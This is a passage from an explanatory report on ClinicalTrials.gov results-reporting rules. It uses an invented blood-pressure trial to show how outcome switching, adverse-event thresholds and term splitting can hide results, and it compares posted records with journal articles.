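| Everyone assigned (200, 200) | −1.0 mm Hg (p = 0.38) | −2.0 mm Hg (p = 0.09) |
| Completers only (164, 182) | −2.0 mm Hg (p = 0.12) | −3.2 mm Hg (p = 0.01) |

The planned analysis, in the top left, found no convincing effect. The p-value falls below 0.05 only when both changes are made. The company wants to announce that its drug lowered systolic pressure by 3.2 mm Hg more than the placebo.

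If the sponsor files truthfully and doesn't change its registration, it must post the 12-week outcome. It doesn't have to post the 8-week outcome, which is post hoc, but it does so because that is the result it wants people to see. For both outcomes, it analyzes only the participants who completed the trial.

| Field | Registered outcome | Added outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mean change in systolic pressure from baseline | Mean change in systolic pressure from baseline |
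| Time point | 12 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Type | Primary | Post hoc |
| Number analysed (drug, placebo) | 164, 182 | 164, 182 |
| Reason for difference from number assigned | Participants who completed the trial | Participants who completed the trial |
| Drug, mean (standard deviation), mm Hg | −9.0 (12.0) | −10.5 (12.0) |
| Placebo, mean (standard deviation), mm Hg | −7.0 (12.0) | −7.3 (12.0) |
| Difference (95% confidence interval), mm Hg | −2.0 (−4.5 to 0.5) | −3.2 (−5.7 to −0.7) |
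| p-value and method | 0.12, two-sided t-test | 0.01, two-sided t-test |

Two fields show the switch to 8 weeks. The type label shows that the company chose the favourable outcome after collecting the data, and the time point shows how that outcome differs from the registered one. The 12-week table matters even more, because readers can see from it, without checking any other document, that the drug did not clearly beat the placebo on the outcome the company had said was most important.

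The number analysed is 164 on the drug and 182 on the placebo, although the flow table shows that 200 people started in each arm. According to the next field, the company left out everyone who did not complete the trial. Readers can estimate how much this exclusion increased the drug's apparent benefit. If they assume that the missing people did not improve, the average fall across the whole drug arm is 9.0 × 164 ÷ 200, or about 7.4 mm Hg. For the placebo arm, it is 7.0 × 182 ÷ 200, or about 6.4 mm Hg. The difference shrinks from 2.0 to 1.0 mm Hg, which is the result of the planned analysis.

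However, the record does not contain that planned analysis. The company specified it in advance and carried it out, so it seems to meet the first condition for posting. But the posted table covers only completers, and the company could argue that an analysis of all 400 people uses a different population and does not rely on the posted data. Readers may not find the p-value of 0.38 anywhere. They can learn that the company planned to analyze everyone only from the uploaded plan, because no required field includes this information.

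Requiring the company to report its statistical method and confidence level makes some smaller tricks easier to spot. A one-sided test looks for a difference in only one direction, and when the result lies in that direction, its p-value is half that of the two-sided test. If the company had kept all 400 participants and used the 8-week reading, a one-sided test would have reduced its p-value from 0.09 to 0.045. But the form lists one-sided and two-sided t-tests separately, so the company would have to select the one-sided test. The company could also report an 80% confidence interval for the 12-week difference in completers, which runs from −3.7 to −0.3 mm Hg and, because it excludes zero, appears to show an effect. But it would have to enter the confidence level, and a reader who knows that 95% is customary would notice.

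A less candid company might change the registered time point from 12 weeks to 8 just before filing, and the system would copy the new version into the results form. The record would then have a single table with the type "primary", a time point of 8 weeks and a p-value of 0.01. The 12-week result would be missing from the current page. Readers could still detect the exclusions from the number analysed, but they couldn't tell from the outcome table that the time point had changed.

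The label could be false, since the regulation defines a primary outcome by what the protocol specifies, and the protocol still lists 12 weeks. If the company amended the protocol first, it is harder to tell whether the label is false, because an outcome measure has to be "pre-specified" but the definition sets no deadline for specifying it.

The earlier version of the record is still public and lists the 12-week outcome. The record also includes the primary completion date, when the researchers collected the last data for the primary outcome. If the company changed the time point after that date, it already had all the readings. An earlier change is harder to judge, because the dates do not show whether anyone at the company had seen how the two arms were doing.

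## What the rule requires on adverse events, and how the 5 percent threshold works

In the invented trial, 18 people on the blood-pressure drug and five on the placebo stopped because of an adverse event, but the flow table did not show what those events were. Readers would look for them in the adverse event tables. The 2007 statute required HHS to find the best way to present harms in a form "useful and not misleading to patients, physicians, and scientists". HHS missed the deadline, so the statute's default took effect in September 2009. It required one table of serious adverse events and one of other adverse events with a frequency above 5 percent. The Final Rule kept both and added a table of deaths from any cause.

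A company that files truthfully has little room to omit deaths or serious events, because those tables have no cut-off. But it can leave out a common side effect that falls below the 5 percent cut-off for other events, including the one that made people drop out of the invented trial.

### The three tables

For each table, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the number of people affected and the number at risk, by arm or comparison group. "At risk" means included in the assessment. The tables of serious and other events also need a row for each type of event, with a descriptive term, the organ system involved, and its own numbers affected and at risk. The form calculates the percentages. The top-line figures for the invented trial look like this:

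| Participants affected, out of 200 at risk | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---:|---:|
| Death from any cause | 2 | 1 |
| Any serious adverse event | 9 | 5 |
| Any other adverse event above the threshold | 36 | 30 |

The form fills in the number at risk for each event from the arm's total, but the company can change it, for example if the researchers ran a blood test on only some participants. The library's staff compare the number at risk with the number of participants listed in the flow table as starting the trial, and expect an explanation if the two differ. *Adverse Events Module* (Williams, 2011), a training talk for sponsors by a National Library of Medicine official, describes a record that listed zero participants affected and zero at risk. A hurried reader could have taken this to mean that the treatment was perfectly safe. When the staff asked about it, the sponsor explained that the trial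 had not collected data on adverse events.

The statute required the "number and frequency" of adverse events but did not specify whether to count events or people, and HHS chose people. In its proposed rule of November 2014, HHS gave the example of 20 headaches in an arm of 100 participants, which could mean that 20 people had one headache each or that one person had all 20. Counting people distinguishes these cases and also lets readers compare the number harmed with the number who benefited. The company may add the number of occurrences, and nearly half of the relevant records filed in 2012 included it.

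HHS added the mortality table because readers could not always work out the number of deaths from the rest of the record. For instance, a row for heart attacks in the table of serious adverse events shows how many people had one but not how many died. All but one of the commenters on this point supported the mortality table. The other feared that it would make participants easier to identify, but HHS expected this concern to justify a waiver only rarely, because the table contains only totals.

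The mortality table must also include every death reported elsewhere in the record, such as in the flow table, and any other death the company recorded, even if the protocol did not call for reporting deaths, according to the National Library of Medicine's training slides, *Adverse Event Information* (2024). The flow table for the invented trial lists two deaths on the drug and one on the placebo as reasons for leaving, so the company must enter at least those numbers in the mortality table. It might have to enter larger ones, because someone who finished the 12 weeks and died two weeks later would count as a completer in the flow table but would belong in the mortality table if the company was still following participants.

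The serious table includes every type of serious event, even if it happened to one person, so an event's classification can determine whether it is reported. Suppose one participant on the drug faints and spends a night in hospital. The hospital stay makes the event serious, so it gets a row. Another participant faints, receives treatment in an emergency room and goes home. Under the regulation, this event may count as serious if, on "appropriate medical judgment", it put the person in jeopardy and might have required treatment to prevent something worse. If the company's doctors decide it did not, the event belongs in the table of other events, where a single case in an arm of 200 need not appear.

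### How the company looked for harm

One of the two required fields on how the company collected adverse events is the time frame, the period over which it counted them. This helps readers notice when a company has stopped counting on a convenient date. If the blood-pressure company measured its outcome at 12 weeks but counted harms for only eight, readers can see the mismatch. A company that files its main results while still collecting adverse events must give both the period reported so far and the full period planned. The time frame used to be optional, and in 2015 about 40% of the relevant records omitted it.

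The other field is the collection approach, which has two options. A systematic assessment checks for events with a specific method, such as a checklist, a questionnaire or regular laboratory tests. A non-systematic assessment relies on participants to mention problems themselves, and it typically finds fewer. One commenter wanted a free-text answer because collection methods are hard to sort into two types. HHS kept the two options so that readers would get consistent answers, and left the details to an optional description.

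The boundary between systematic and non-systematic assessment is not entirely clear. In many trials, an investigator asks at each visit whether the participant has had any problems. The Federal Register classes this general question as non-systematic, and says more specific questions at regular intervals could be systematic. But the form's definition gives "regular investigator assessment" as an example of a systematic method, so two companies that asked the same question could choose different options.

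The company still decides how actively to look for adverse events, which can determine whether an event reaches the table. Suppose that, of 200 people on the drug, 24 would report dizziness if asked but only nine would mention it unprompted. A company that asks has to list dizziness at 12%. A company that waits for complaints can leave it out, because its rate is only 4.5%, although it has to select "non-systematic" as its collection method.

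A protocol can also limit collection to certain organs or to unexpected events. The company then reports what it collected and explains in a free-text field how its definition of an adverse event differs from the regulation's. Some commenters wanted the rule to cover only events collected "per protocol". HHS instead wrote "collected during" the trial, so that a company could not omit a recorded harm just because the protocol had not anticipated it.

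### What "exceed 5 percent" means

The frequency threshold applies only to "other" adverse events. The company may set it anywhere from 0 to 5 percent and must state the value in the record (*Adverse Event Data Preparation Checklist*, ClinicalTrials.gov, 2017). It must then list every event whose frequency exceeds that value in at least one arm, and give the numbers for all arms so readers can compare the drug with the placebo.

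In an arm of 200 people, 5 percent is ten people. An event with ten cases does not exceed the threshold and can be left out of the table, but an event with 11 cases (5.5%) must be included. The official explanations are inconsistent on this. The summary at the front of the Final Rule's preamble gives the threshold as "5 percent or more", which would include an event with ten cases, and Williams at one point told sponsors "at least 5 percent". The regulation, whose wording is binding, uses "exceed", as does the statute.

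The table shows the more common other adverse events in the invented trial. The last column gives the highest whole-number threshold at which each event would appear.

| Event | Drug (of 200) | Placebo (of 200) | Higher of the two rates | Appears at a threshold of |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Headache | 16 | 22 | 11.0% | 5% or lower |
| Swollen ankles | 14 | 5 | 7.0% | 5% or lower |
| Cough | 11 | 6 | 5.5% | 5% or lower |
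| Fatigue | 10 | 3 | 5.0% | 4% or lower |
| Nausea | 3 | 9 | 4.5% | 4% or lower |
| Dizziness | 7 | 2 | 3.5% | 3% or lower |
| Light-headedness | 6 | 1 | 3.0% | 2% or lower |
| Vertigo | 5 | 1 | 2.5% | 2% or lower |

At the 5 percent threshold, the company lists headache, swollen ankles and cough, and can leave out the other five events. Fatigue misses the threshold by one case. Fatigue would also have been listed if six people in the drug arm had never taken a pill and the company had counted only the other 194 as at risk, since ten out of 194 is 5.2%.

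The threshold doesn't depend on how the arms compare. If ten people on the drug had an event and nobody on the placebo did, the event could be left out of the table, even though chance alone would produce a split that uneven only about 0.2% of the time. In a trial with 2,000 people per arm, a company could even leave out an event that affected 100 people on the drug and 40 on the placebo, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a million trials. In a very small trial, almost every event has to be listed, because a single case in an arm of 19 people is 5.3%.

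### Why one threshold, and why a ceiling

HHS gave two reasons for its design in the Federal Register, both about bias. A company that chooses a threshold below 5 percent has to use it for every event and every arm, because varying it would let the company pick which harms to show. The invented company might want to list nausea, which was three times as common on the placebo. It would have to lower the threshold to 4 percent, and then it would also have to list fatigue, which was more than three times as common on the drug. If it could set a separate threshold for each event, it could list nausea and leave fatigue out.

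The ceiling prevents a company from setting the threshold so high that the table omits important harms. At 10 percent, the invented company's table would have a single row, for headache, which was more common on the placebo. Journal articles have no such ceiling. *Cardiovascular Eligibility Criteria and Adverse Event Reporting*, a review of trials that combined two types of cancer drug, found that the main articles for six trials reported only events with a frequency of at least 10 percent, and those for five others used a minimum of 20 or 25 percent.

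Setting a cut-off for reporting adverse events involves more than choosing a number. *Opportunities for selective reporting of harms in randomized clinical trials* examined reports on two drugs, gabapentin and quetiapine, and found five numerical cut-offs, three ways of choosing the group to which the cut-off applied, and three rules about how much the groups had to differ. Together, these give 5 × 3 × 3 = 45 possible ways to decide which events to report. Under the Final Rule, the company chooses only the number. It must report every event that passes the cut-off in any arm, even if the arms had similar rates.

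The company can choose its threshold after seeing the data. This matters less than it does for outcomes, because lowering the threshold can only add events, and the company must always report at least those that a 5 percent threshold would include.

### The case for zero

Some commenters asked HHS to require reporting of every non-serious adverse event, in effect a threshold of 0 percent. They said 5 percent had no clear scientific basis and could leave findings unreported. HHS replied that the figure came from the statute, that companies could choose a lower one, and that this approach balanced the burden of reporting every event in every trial against the scientific value of reporting rarer events. It gave no scientific basis for the number. The CONSORT guideline on reporting harms in journal articles discourages any such threshold.

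Requiring companies to report every adverse event would add less work than the argument from burden suggests. A company has to count all its adverse events before it can tell which exceed 5 percent, so a complete list would mostly mean more rows to enter and check. Since 2013, companies have been able to upload those rows from a spreadsheet. A large trial could still produce a very long table, in which readers might overlook the important events among hundreds of single cases. To address this, HHS considered in its 2014 proposal a public display that would highlight the more frequent events, such as those above 20 percent, and let readers adjust the threshold, though they could lower it to see rarer events only if companies had filed them.

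An event cannot exceed 5 percent among everyone who took the drug without exceeding it in at least one arm, though another commenter worried that it could in trials where several arms receive the drug. The combined rate is an average of the arms' rates, weighted by the number of people in each, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them. Suppose that two doses have 200 people each. If ten people on each dose have the event, the combined rate is 20 out of 400, or exactly 5 percent. One more case raises it to 5.25 percent, but it also raises the rate in one arm to 5.5 percent (11 out of 200), so the event has to appear in the table.

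Pooling is more likely to hide an event than to reveal one. If 14 people on the high dose and two on the low dose have swollen ankles, the rate on the high dose is 7%, but the pooled rate is 4%. The regulation applies the threshold to the frequency "within any arm", so the company should list the event even if it reports the two doses as one comparison group. The form's instructions, however, refer to "any arm or comparison group", and a company that applied the test only to its pooled column would leave the event out, and nobody could detect the omission from the posted table.

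### Which thresholds sponsors choose

For about a year before September 2009, reporting adverse events was voluntary and sponsors could set any threshold. HHS used that period to test whether a threshold other than the statutory 5 percent would work better, and kept 5 percent. Williams pointed out in 2011 that sponsors can still report every adverse event by entering zero as the threshold, but few seem to have done so in the early years. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* (Riveros, Dechartres and colleagues, 2013) found that 26 of 202 posted records (13%) gave all adverse events for each arm. Nearly all the others gave only the most common ones.

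Paladin and Pranić (2022), in *Reporting of the safety from allergic rhinitis trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, studied 45 trials for hay fever and related allergies that had both a posted record and a journal article. The median threshold was 5% in the records and 0% in the articles, and 24 of the articles used a lower threshold than the matching record. So for many of these trials, the researchers had the complete counts and were willing to publish them, but filed only what the law required. This suggests that the higher thresholds in the records are more likely due to habit or convenience than to concealment.

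Some sponsors in that sample chose a threshold below the maximum. Paladin and Pranić give a confidence interval of 2.77% to 4.09% for the threshold. That interval excludes the median of 5%, so it is probably for the mean, and a mean of about 3.4% would require a sizeable minority of lower thresholds. Allergy trials may not be typical, but researchers could check a much larger sample in AACT, a public database built from ClinicalTrials.gov records, which stores each record's threshold as a whole number in its own field.

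### Events split below the threshold

The threshold applies to each term separately, and the company chooses the terms. In the invented trial, seven people on the drug had dizziness, six had light-headedness and five had vertigo. None of the three exceeds 5 percent, so none has to appear. If no one reported more than one of them, they affected 18 people on the drug, or 9 percent, against four people on the placebo, or 2 percent. Had the company grouped them under a single term, that term would have been the most common harm on the drug and would have had to appear. The flow table shows that 18 people stopped taking the drug because of an adverse event. This complaint may well be the reason, but it would not appear in the adverse event tables.

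This can happen without the company intending it. Participants describe the same sensation in different words, and a doctor may have good reason to record vertigo separately. But a company that wanted to hide the problem could do it this way without entering a false number.

The total at the top of the table does not help, because it counts only people who had at least one event above the threshold. The 36 people in the drug arm's total had headaches, swollen ankles or coughs, and do not include anyone whose only complaint was dizziness. Splitting matters much less in the serious table, where each of the three terms would have its own row and the total would include everyone affected.

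HHS had proposed a field for the total number of people affected within each organ system, which would have exposed some splitting of events into narrower terms. Its 2014 proposal compared a trial that lists five people with "rash" with another that lists two people for each of three specific rashes. The second trial could have from two to six people with a rash, depending on how many had more than one kind, so readers can't tell which trial had more unless they also see a total for skin disorders.

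Many commenters opposed the new totals, arguing that researchers did not routinely add up events in this way, that the work would fall heavily on academic medical centres, and that the statute did not authorise the requirement. HHS maintained that it had the authority, but dropped the totals because of the burden. The company must still assign each event to one of 27 categories, mostly organ systems, and the menu has no "other" option.

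In the invented trial, the totals would have helped. Headache, dizziness and light-headedness all belong to the nervous system category. If 27 people on the drug had a nervous system complaint and the only row listed was headache, with 16, readers would know that at least 11 people had another complaint in that category. But the company could have put vertigo under "Ear and labyrinth disorders", where it would not have added to that total.

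The proposal was also flawed because it required totals only for categories with at least one listed event. For the rest, the system would have treated the share of people affected as below the threshold. Without the headaches, the nervous system category would have had no listed event, so the system would have treated its rate as below 5 percent even though 13 people, or 6.5 percent, had dizziness or light-headedness. A better version would have required a total for every category.

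A standard vocabulary would have dealt with splitting more directly. If it classed light-headedness as a form of dizziness, the company would have had to combine the two, and the combined count of up to 13 people would have been enough to put dizziness in the table. HHS decided not to require one. Drug companies widely used MedDRA, an international dictionary of medical terms for regulators, but device makers and universities often used other vocabularies or none. HHS thought that converting terms after a trial could lose or misrepresent data. It also considered requiring a single vocabulary only for trials that started after a future date, but concluded that researchers did not agree on one that suited every kind of trial.

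Sponsors may name the vocabulary they used. *The quality of reporting general safety parameters and immune-related adverse events* found that all 34 cancer immunotherapy trials it examined, each with posted results, named MedDRA. The wording varies much more across the whole site. OHDSI's *Clinical Trials Standardization Incidence Calculation* (2024), from a research network that standardises health data, found 29,769 different text entries for conditions such as headache and nausea in 7,543 trials. It matched 25,006 of them to 9,134 standard concepts, or nearly three wordings for each concept, and could not match the remaining 16%. Because HHS did not require sponsors to convert their terms, anyone who wants to compare harms across trials has to convert them first.

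### The decision not to ask what caused the harm

HHS also considered asking companies which serious events they attributed to the treatment. Some commenters wanted this information for other events as well, and one wanted the tables limited to serious events and those the company considered related to the treatment. They feared that readers would otherwise blame a drug for every illness that occurred during its trial.

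Opponents replied that researchers had no agreed method for judging the cause of a single event, so the answers would vary from trial to trial. One cited FDA guidance that tells its reviewers to "discount" such judgements, and another wanted HHS to prohibit them. HHS agreed that they were subjective. Doctors need to make them during a trial to protect participants, but once it is over, comparing how often the event occurred in each arm is a better method. If 14 people on the drug and five on the placebo have swollen ankles, readers can see that the drug probably contributed without the company's doctors judging each case.

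If the rule had counted only events attributed to the drug, more types of event could have fallen below the 5 percent threshold. For example, if the company's doctors blamed the drug for only eight of the 14 cases of swollen ankles, the rate would fall from 7% to 4%, and swollen ankles would disappear from the table. Of the 45 journal articles that Paladin and Pranić studied, four included only the other adverse events that their authors considered related to treatment, and all four reported fewer than the matching record. One article omitted a death for the same reason. Among the cancer trials in *Cardiovascular Eligibility Criteria and Adverse Event Reporting*, five reported only the deaths that the investigators attributed to treatment.

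Leaving out the company's opinion loses useful information when an event is rare. If two people on the drug develop liver failure and nobody on the placebo does, comparing the arms cannot show whether the drug or chance was responsible. A doctor who saw a patient's liver recover when the drug stopped and worsen when it resumed would have strong evidence that the drug was the cause, but the tables have no required field for it.

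## Protocols, publication restrictions and the decision against narrative summaries

The tables do not answer every question about the invented blood-pressure trial. They contain no p-value for the analysis the company planned, and they do not show exactly what its doctors asked participants about side effects. Readers may find the answers in the protocol and statistical analysis plan, which the company must upload with its results. The company must also disclose whether it can restrict what outside investigators publish. But the record contains no written summary of the findings, because HHS saw no reliable way to keep such summaries from becoming promotional.

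### The protocol and the statistical analysis plan

The 2007 statute called for the full protocol, or as much information about it as readers need to evaluate the results. In 2014 HHS proposed not to require the protocol because it thought the form's data elements might be enough, but it changed its mind after reading the comments. Supporters pointed out that journal editors sometimes receive manuscripts whose outcomes do not match the registered ones, and could check those manuscripts against the protocol. They added that uploading an existing document takes little work. Opponents argued that protocols would confuse the public, discourage people from joining trials and expose business secrets. HHS replied in the Federal Register that the upload could not affect recruitment, because it is due only with the results.

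Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company must upload the protocol, and the statistical analysis plan if it is a separate document. Both must include every amendment that applies to all the trial's sites and that an ethics board approved before the submission. A cover page gives the trial's official title, its registry number if it has one, and the document's date. HHS sets no standard for what the documents contain, so a company can comply by uploading a vague plan.

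In the invented trial, readers could already estimate from the tables that the drug's advantage shrinks to 1.0 mm Hg across all 400 participants, but only by assuming that the people who left did not improve. The plan confirms that the company meant to use that assumption, so readers can now calculate the p-value the company left out. Recording zero change for the 36 people who left the drug arm and the 18 who left the placebo arm gives standard deviations of 11.4 and 11.6 mm Hg. The standard error of the difference is √(11.4² ÷ 200 + 11.6² ÷ 200), or about 1.15 mm Hg, which gives a p-value of about 0.38.

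This works only because the rule for missing readings is simple. If the plan had called for estimating each missing reading from that person's earlier ones, the reader would need data on individual participants, which the record does not contain. The reader would still know that a planned analysis was missing. More generally, a systematic review, *Evidence for the Selective Reporting of Analyses and Discrepancies in Clinical Trials*, treats a protocol or analysis plan as essential for judging whether the published results are a selected subset of the analyses that researchers ran.

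The protocol can also fill gaps in the other tables. It may show that the company measured kidney function as an exploratory outcome and posted nothing about it, or that doctors had a symptom checklist that included dizziness. But the reader has to look for these things in a long technical document, and software cannot check them the way it checks whether a column adds up.

### Late publication, missing versions and redaction

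The main weakness of the upload is its timing. A company generally has a year to file its results, and up to two more if it is testing a product that the FDA has not yet approved. NIH then has 30 days to post them. The public may first see the analysis plan three years after the company had all its blood-pressure readings. A company may upload the documents earlier, according to *ClinicalTrials.gov Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018), the library's checklist for its reviewers, but it is not required to. The journal *Trials* encourages investigators to publish their protocols while they are still recruiting (*Review and publication of protocol submissions to Trials*). HHS preferred the later date partly to protect companies from competitors, and partly because the document would by then include all the amendments.

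The date on the cover page helps somewhat. If the analysis plan is dated before the researchers finished collecting data, the company is unlikely to have written it to fit the results. A later date is harder to interpret. Under international guidance, researchers should settle their analysis before "breaking the blind", that is, before they learn who received which treatment. Unblinding can happen well after data collection ends, and the record has no required field for its date.

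The date also belongs to the latest version. A company that wrote its plan in 2021 would upload a document dated 2024 whether it had corrected a typing error that year or rewritten its primary analysis. The library's reviewers expect the most recent version and object to tracked changes unless these appear to be part of what the ethics board saw. The invented company could thus replace 12 weeks with 8 in its protocol, obtain the board's approval and upload a clean copy. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing protocols, advises researchers to record amendments in each new version, but the Final Rule does not require a list of changes. The Institute of Medicine report that helped persuade HHS had recommended sharing all versions. The public history of the registration may be better evidence of a switched outcome than the protocol.

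Before uploading either document, the company may black out personal details, trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It may not black out anything the rule requires elsewhere in the record, such as the name of the drug. HHS does not intend to check whether redacted passages contained secrets, though it may contact a company that seems to have removed required information. One commenter worried that companies would remove details readers need. If the invented company redacted the planned analysis of all 400 participants, it would have to treat an ordinary t-test as a business secret, and readers would see the blacked-out passage. HHS thought analysis plans were unlikely to contain proprietary information.

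Many records have no documents to check. *Evaluating the discoverability of supporting research materials in ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 4% of records for federally funded COVID-19 studies shared all three types of supporting document, so a reader who looked up one of these studies could rarely compare it with a full set. The figure does not measure how many sponsors broke the Final Rule, because the rule generally makes the consent form optional and requires the other two documents only when results are due.

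### Restrictions on outside investigators

Companies often hire doctors at universities and hospitals to run their trials. If a company's account of the results is slanted, these investigators are among the few people who might know, but their contracts may limit what they can publish. In the "certain agreements" field, the company must state whether the principal investigator, who is in charge of the trial's science, is its employee. If not, it must state whether any agreement restricts that person's ability to discuss or publish the results after the primary completion date. It does not have to report agreements that only protect participants' privacy under the law.

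The form then offers three descriptions of the restriction. In the first two, the company can review a manuscript and delay it for a limited time, but cannot require changes or extend the delay on its own. The third, "Other", covers everything else, and the company can explain it in up to 500 characters. If the company has different agreements with several investigators, it selects the most restrictive.

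Soon after the requirement took effect, Williams, Tse and Zarin examined 594 posted records in *Characterizing Sponsor-Imposed Restrictions on Disclosing Results of Clinical Trials* (2009). Of the 513 records whose investigators were not employees of the sponsor, 415 (81%) reported a restriction on disclosing results. The share was 93% for industry sponsors and 13% for other sponsors.

| Type of restriction | Records | Share of restricted records |
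|---|---:|---:|
| Delay of up to 60 days | 35 | 8% |
| Delay of 61 to 180 days | 72 | 17% |
| Other | 308 | 74% |

The two specific options covered only a quarter of the restrictions. Half of the "other" agreements, 153 in all, made investigators wait until the combined results from all sites were public. This has a scientific justification, since results from one hospital's patients may misrepresent the whole trial. But 65 of the 153 set no date after which investigators could publish anyway. In 59 trials, the agreement did not allow the investigator to disclose results at all. Williams and colleagues concluded that the form needed more categories, but it still has the same three.

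Whether a sponsor can delay publication or veto it matters a great deal for selective reporting. If an outside investigator in the invented trial wanted to publish the dizziness cases that the company split among three terms, a 60-day delay would only postpone the article, but a right of approval could prevent it. The regulation requires a company with such a veto to disclose that a restriction exists, but not what type it is. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* warns that a sponsor's right to disapprove a manuscript may lead to misleading accounts of a trial, though it accepts that some restrictions are appropriate.

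The disclosure is still useful because few other documents provide it. *Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* compared trial protocols with the materials given to prospective participants, and found that those materials never mentioned the constraints on publication. But the ClinicalTrials.gov field covers only principal investigators, so the company discloses nothing about a statistician's contract, and it doesn't have to add anything further about an investigator it employs. It also doesn't have to state whether an outside investigator has the full data. An investigator who is free to publish but has seen only one hospital's results can do little to correct the company's account.

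### Why the record has no narrative summary

Congress wanted two written summaries of each trial, one technical and one in plain language for patients, if HHS found they could be included "without being misleading or promotional". HHS took this to mean that sponsors had to be able to produce acceptable summaries consistently. In 2014 it put off the decision until there was more research, and in 2016 it declined to require either summary.

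The case for a plain-language summary is that most patients cannot understand the tables. Someone with high blood pressure who opens the invented record will find standard deviations and confidence intervals, but no sentence about whether the pill worked. Supporters of technical summaries said these would suit professionals and manufacturers.

Opponents doubted that sponsors could write accurate summaries without promoting their products. Some considered a technical summary redundant because the tables already held the results, and others feared that it would reveal proprietary information before a drug was approved. Opponents also argued that a short plain-language summary might lose the nuances of a complex trial, and that a systematic review of all the evidence would serve patients better than a summary of one trial. One commenter estimated that writing a summary would add four hours to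 each submission.

HHS was also concerned about selection. A trial can have dozens of outcomes and adverse events, and a brief summary has to leave most of them out. The invented company could write: "Blood pressure fell by 10.5 mm Hg after eight weeks of treatment, and 82% of patients completed the trial." Both numbers are correct, but the reader would not learn that blood pressure also fell by 7.3 mm Hg on placebo, that the registered outcome was at 12 weeks, or that 91% of the placebo arm completed the trial. The tables have a required cell for each of those figures.

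Commenters proposed safeguards such as templates, peer review and independent medical writers, but nobody suggested how to test whether these would keep summaries objective. HHS concluded that it had no evidence of a workable method and cited the danger to public health if companies used summaries to promote unapproved uses. As partial substitutes, it offered links to related literature and the option of uploading the trial's consent form, which explains the purpose and risks in ordinary language but was written before anyone knew the results. In June 2026 NIH still described the records as similar in content to publications, but without the narrative summaries or interpretation.

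The European Union, by contrast, requires plain-language summaries of trials completed in its member states. The requirement took full effect on 31 January 2022, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Examining the current value of ClinicalTrials.gov listings for patients and the public*. How much the summaries benefit patients depends partly on whether patients can find them. DIA Global Forum's *Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* cites a 2020 study in which ordinary web searches did not turn up the plain-language results on the European database unless the user entered an identifying number. This supports the case for better search tools, but it does not settle whether companies write the summaries fairly.

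### Free text and the limitations field

A company could get around the decision by writing its summary in one of the form's free-text boxes. HHS therefore specified that the text accompanying a statistical analysis should describe the test and leave out any interpretation or conclusion. The company may write that it used a two-sided t-test and adjusted for baseline pressure. It should not add that the results "confirm a clinically meaningful benefit", because that is a judgement that readers could mistake for part of the official record.

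The library's reviewers apply a similar principle to titles. They prefer "Change in Systolic Blood Pressure" to "Decrease in Systolic Blood Pressure", which presupposes that the drug works. They also object when a company reports results in a sentence instead of a table. Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, in *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*, studied 215 submissions from the summer of 2015 and found that reviewers had flagged written results or conclusions in 47 of them (22%). The sample was not random, but it suggests that many sponsors were used to writing up findings as they would for a journal. The reviewers' checklist rules out written conclusions as "the only means of reporting data", so a promotional sentence next to a complete table might pass.

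Companies can comment on the quality of their results in an optional box, "Limitations and caveats", which allows 500 characters for serious problems such as too few participants or faulty measurements. A company could disclose there, for example, that one clinic's blood-pressure monitor had been reading 5 mm Hg too low, but it has little incentive to do so. The library tells companies to leave free-text fields blank when they have nothing to report, and not to enter "None", so a blank could mean that the trial had no serious problems or that the company preferred not to mention them. A compulsory yes-or-no question, like the one about publication restrictions, would remove that ambiguity, because a company that hid a known problem would have to give a false answer.

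### The ban on misleading submissions

A false answer would breach the regulation, which forbids information that is "false or misleading in any particular". HHS had also proposed that responsible parties certify that each submission was truthful and not misleading. Commenters replied that existing laws already covered this, including the criminal law against false statements to the government. One worried about certifying that nothing in the record could mislead the public when the structured format left so little room for context. HHS knew of no case of the format causing such a misunderstanding, but it dropped the certification and kept the ban on false or misleading information.

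The word "misleading" seems to cover more than false numbers, but it is hard to apply to a company that follows the form's instructions, as the hypothetical company did when it omitted dizziness and posted a table of only the participants who completed the trial. One commenter had suggested that companies instead certify their submissions as "truthful and complete". That would have addressed selective reporting more directly, though HHS would still have had to define a complete record.

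## Posted tables compared with journal articles, before and after 2017

The Final Rule governs what a company files on ClinicalTrials.gov but not what it publishes in a journal. Many trials therefore have both compulsory public tables and an article whose contents the authors and editors chose. Researchers have compared the two for more than a decade to see what the tables add. Some recent comparisons include trials from before and after January 2017, and these come closest to showing what happens when a field becomes compulsory.

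### How a comparison works

Researchers sample trials with posted results and look for the matching articles, usually by searching for each trial's registry number. Two people then typically extract the same items from the record and the article, such as the number of participants with a serious adverse event, and compare them.

An article can omit something in the record or contradict it. The invented blood-pressure company posted nine people with a serious adverse event on the drug and five on the placebo. If its article says only that patients tolerated the drug well, researchers record an omission. If the article reports six and five instead, they record an inconsistency. Many studies count both as "discrepancies", along with small differences in dates or descriptions. The total can be alarmingly high, but it doesn't show how many articles would mislead a doctor.

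Studies that compare posted tables with journal articles leave out trials whose sponsors never filed results and trials that never led to an article. In *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov*, Riveros and colleagues found no matching article for 297 of 594 trials with posted results. For those trials, the ClinicalTrials.gov record may have been the only detailed public account. The remaining trials probably come from sponsors who are more diligent than average, so both the tables and the articles may look better in these studies than they are in general.

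### Records and articles before the rule

Riveros and colleagues compared posted tables with journal articles for 202 drug trials, most of them funded by industry, that had results on ClinicalTrials.gov in March 2012. They called a source complete if it gave the numbers a researcher would need to combine the trial with others.

| Complete reporting of | Posted record | Journal article |
|---|---:|---:|
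| Participant flow | 64% | 48% |
| Primary outcome | 79% | 69% |
| Adverse events | 73% | 45% |
| Serious adverse events | 99% | 63% |

The gap between posted tables and journal articles was widest for serious adverse events, where the form already had a compulsory table with no frequency cut-off, and narrowest for the primary outcome, which authors usually want to publish. Twenty-nine articles listed only the adverse events that differed significantly between the arms. No posted record did this, because the form lets sponsors filter events only by frequency.

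Journal articles were more likely than posted records to report items that the form did not require. The number of people assessed for eligibility appeared in 65% of articles but only 1% of records, and the number who received their assigned treatment appeared in 40% of articles and 14% of records.

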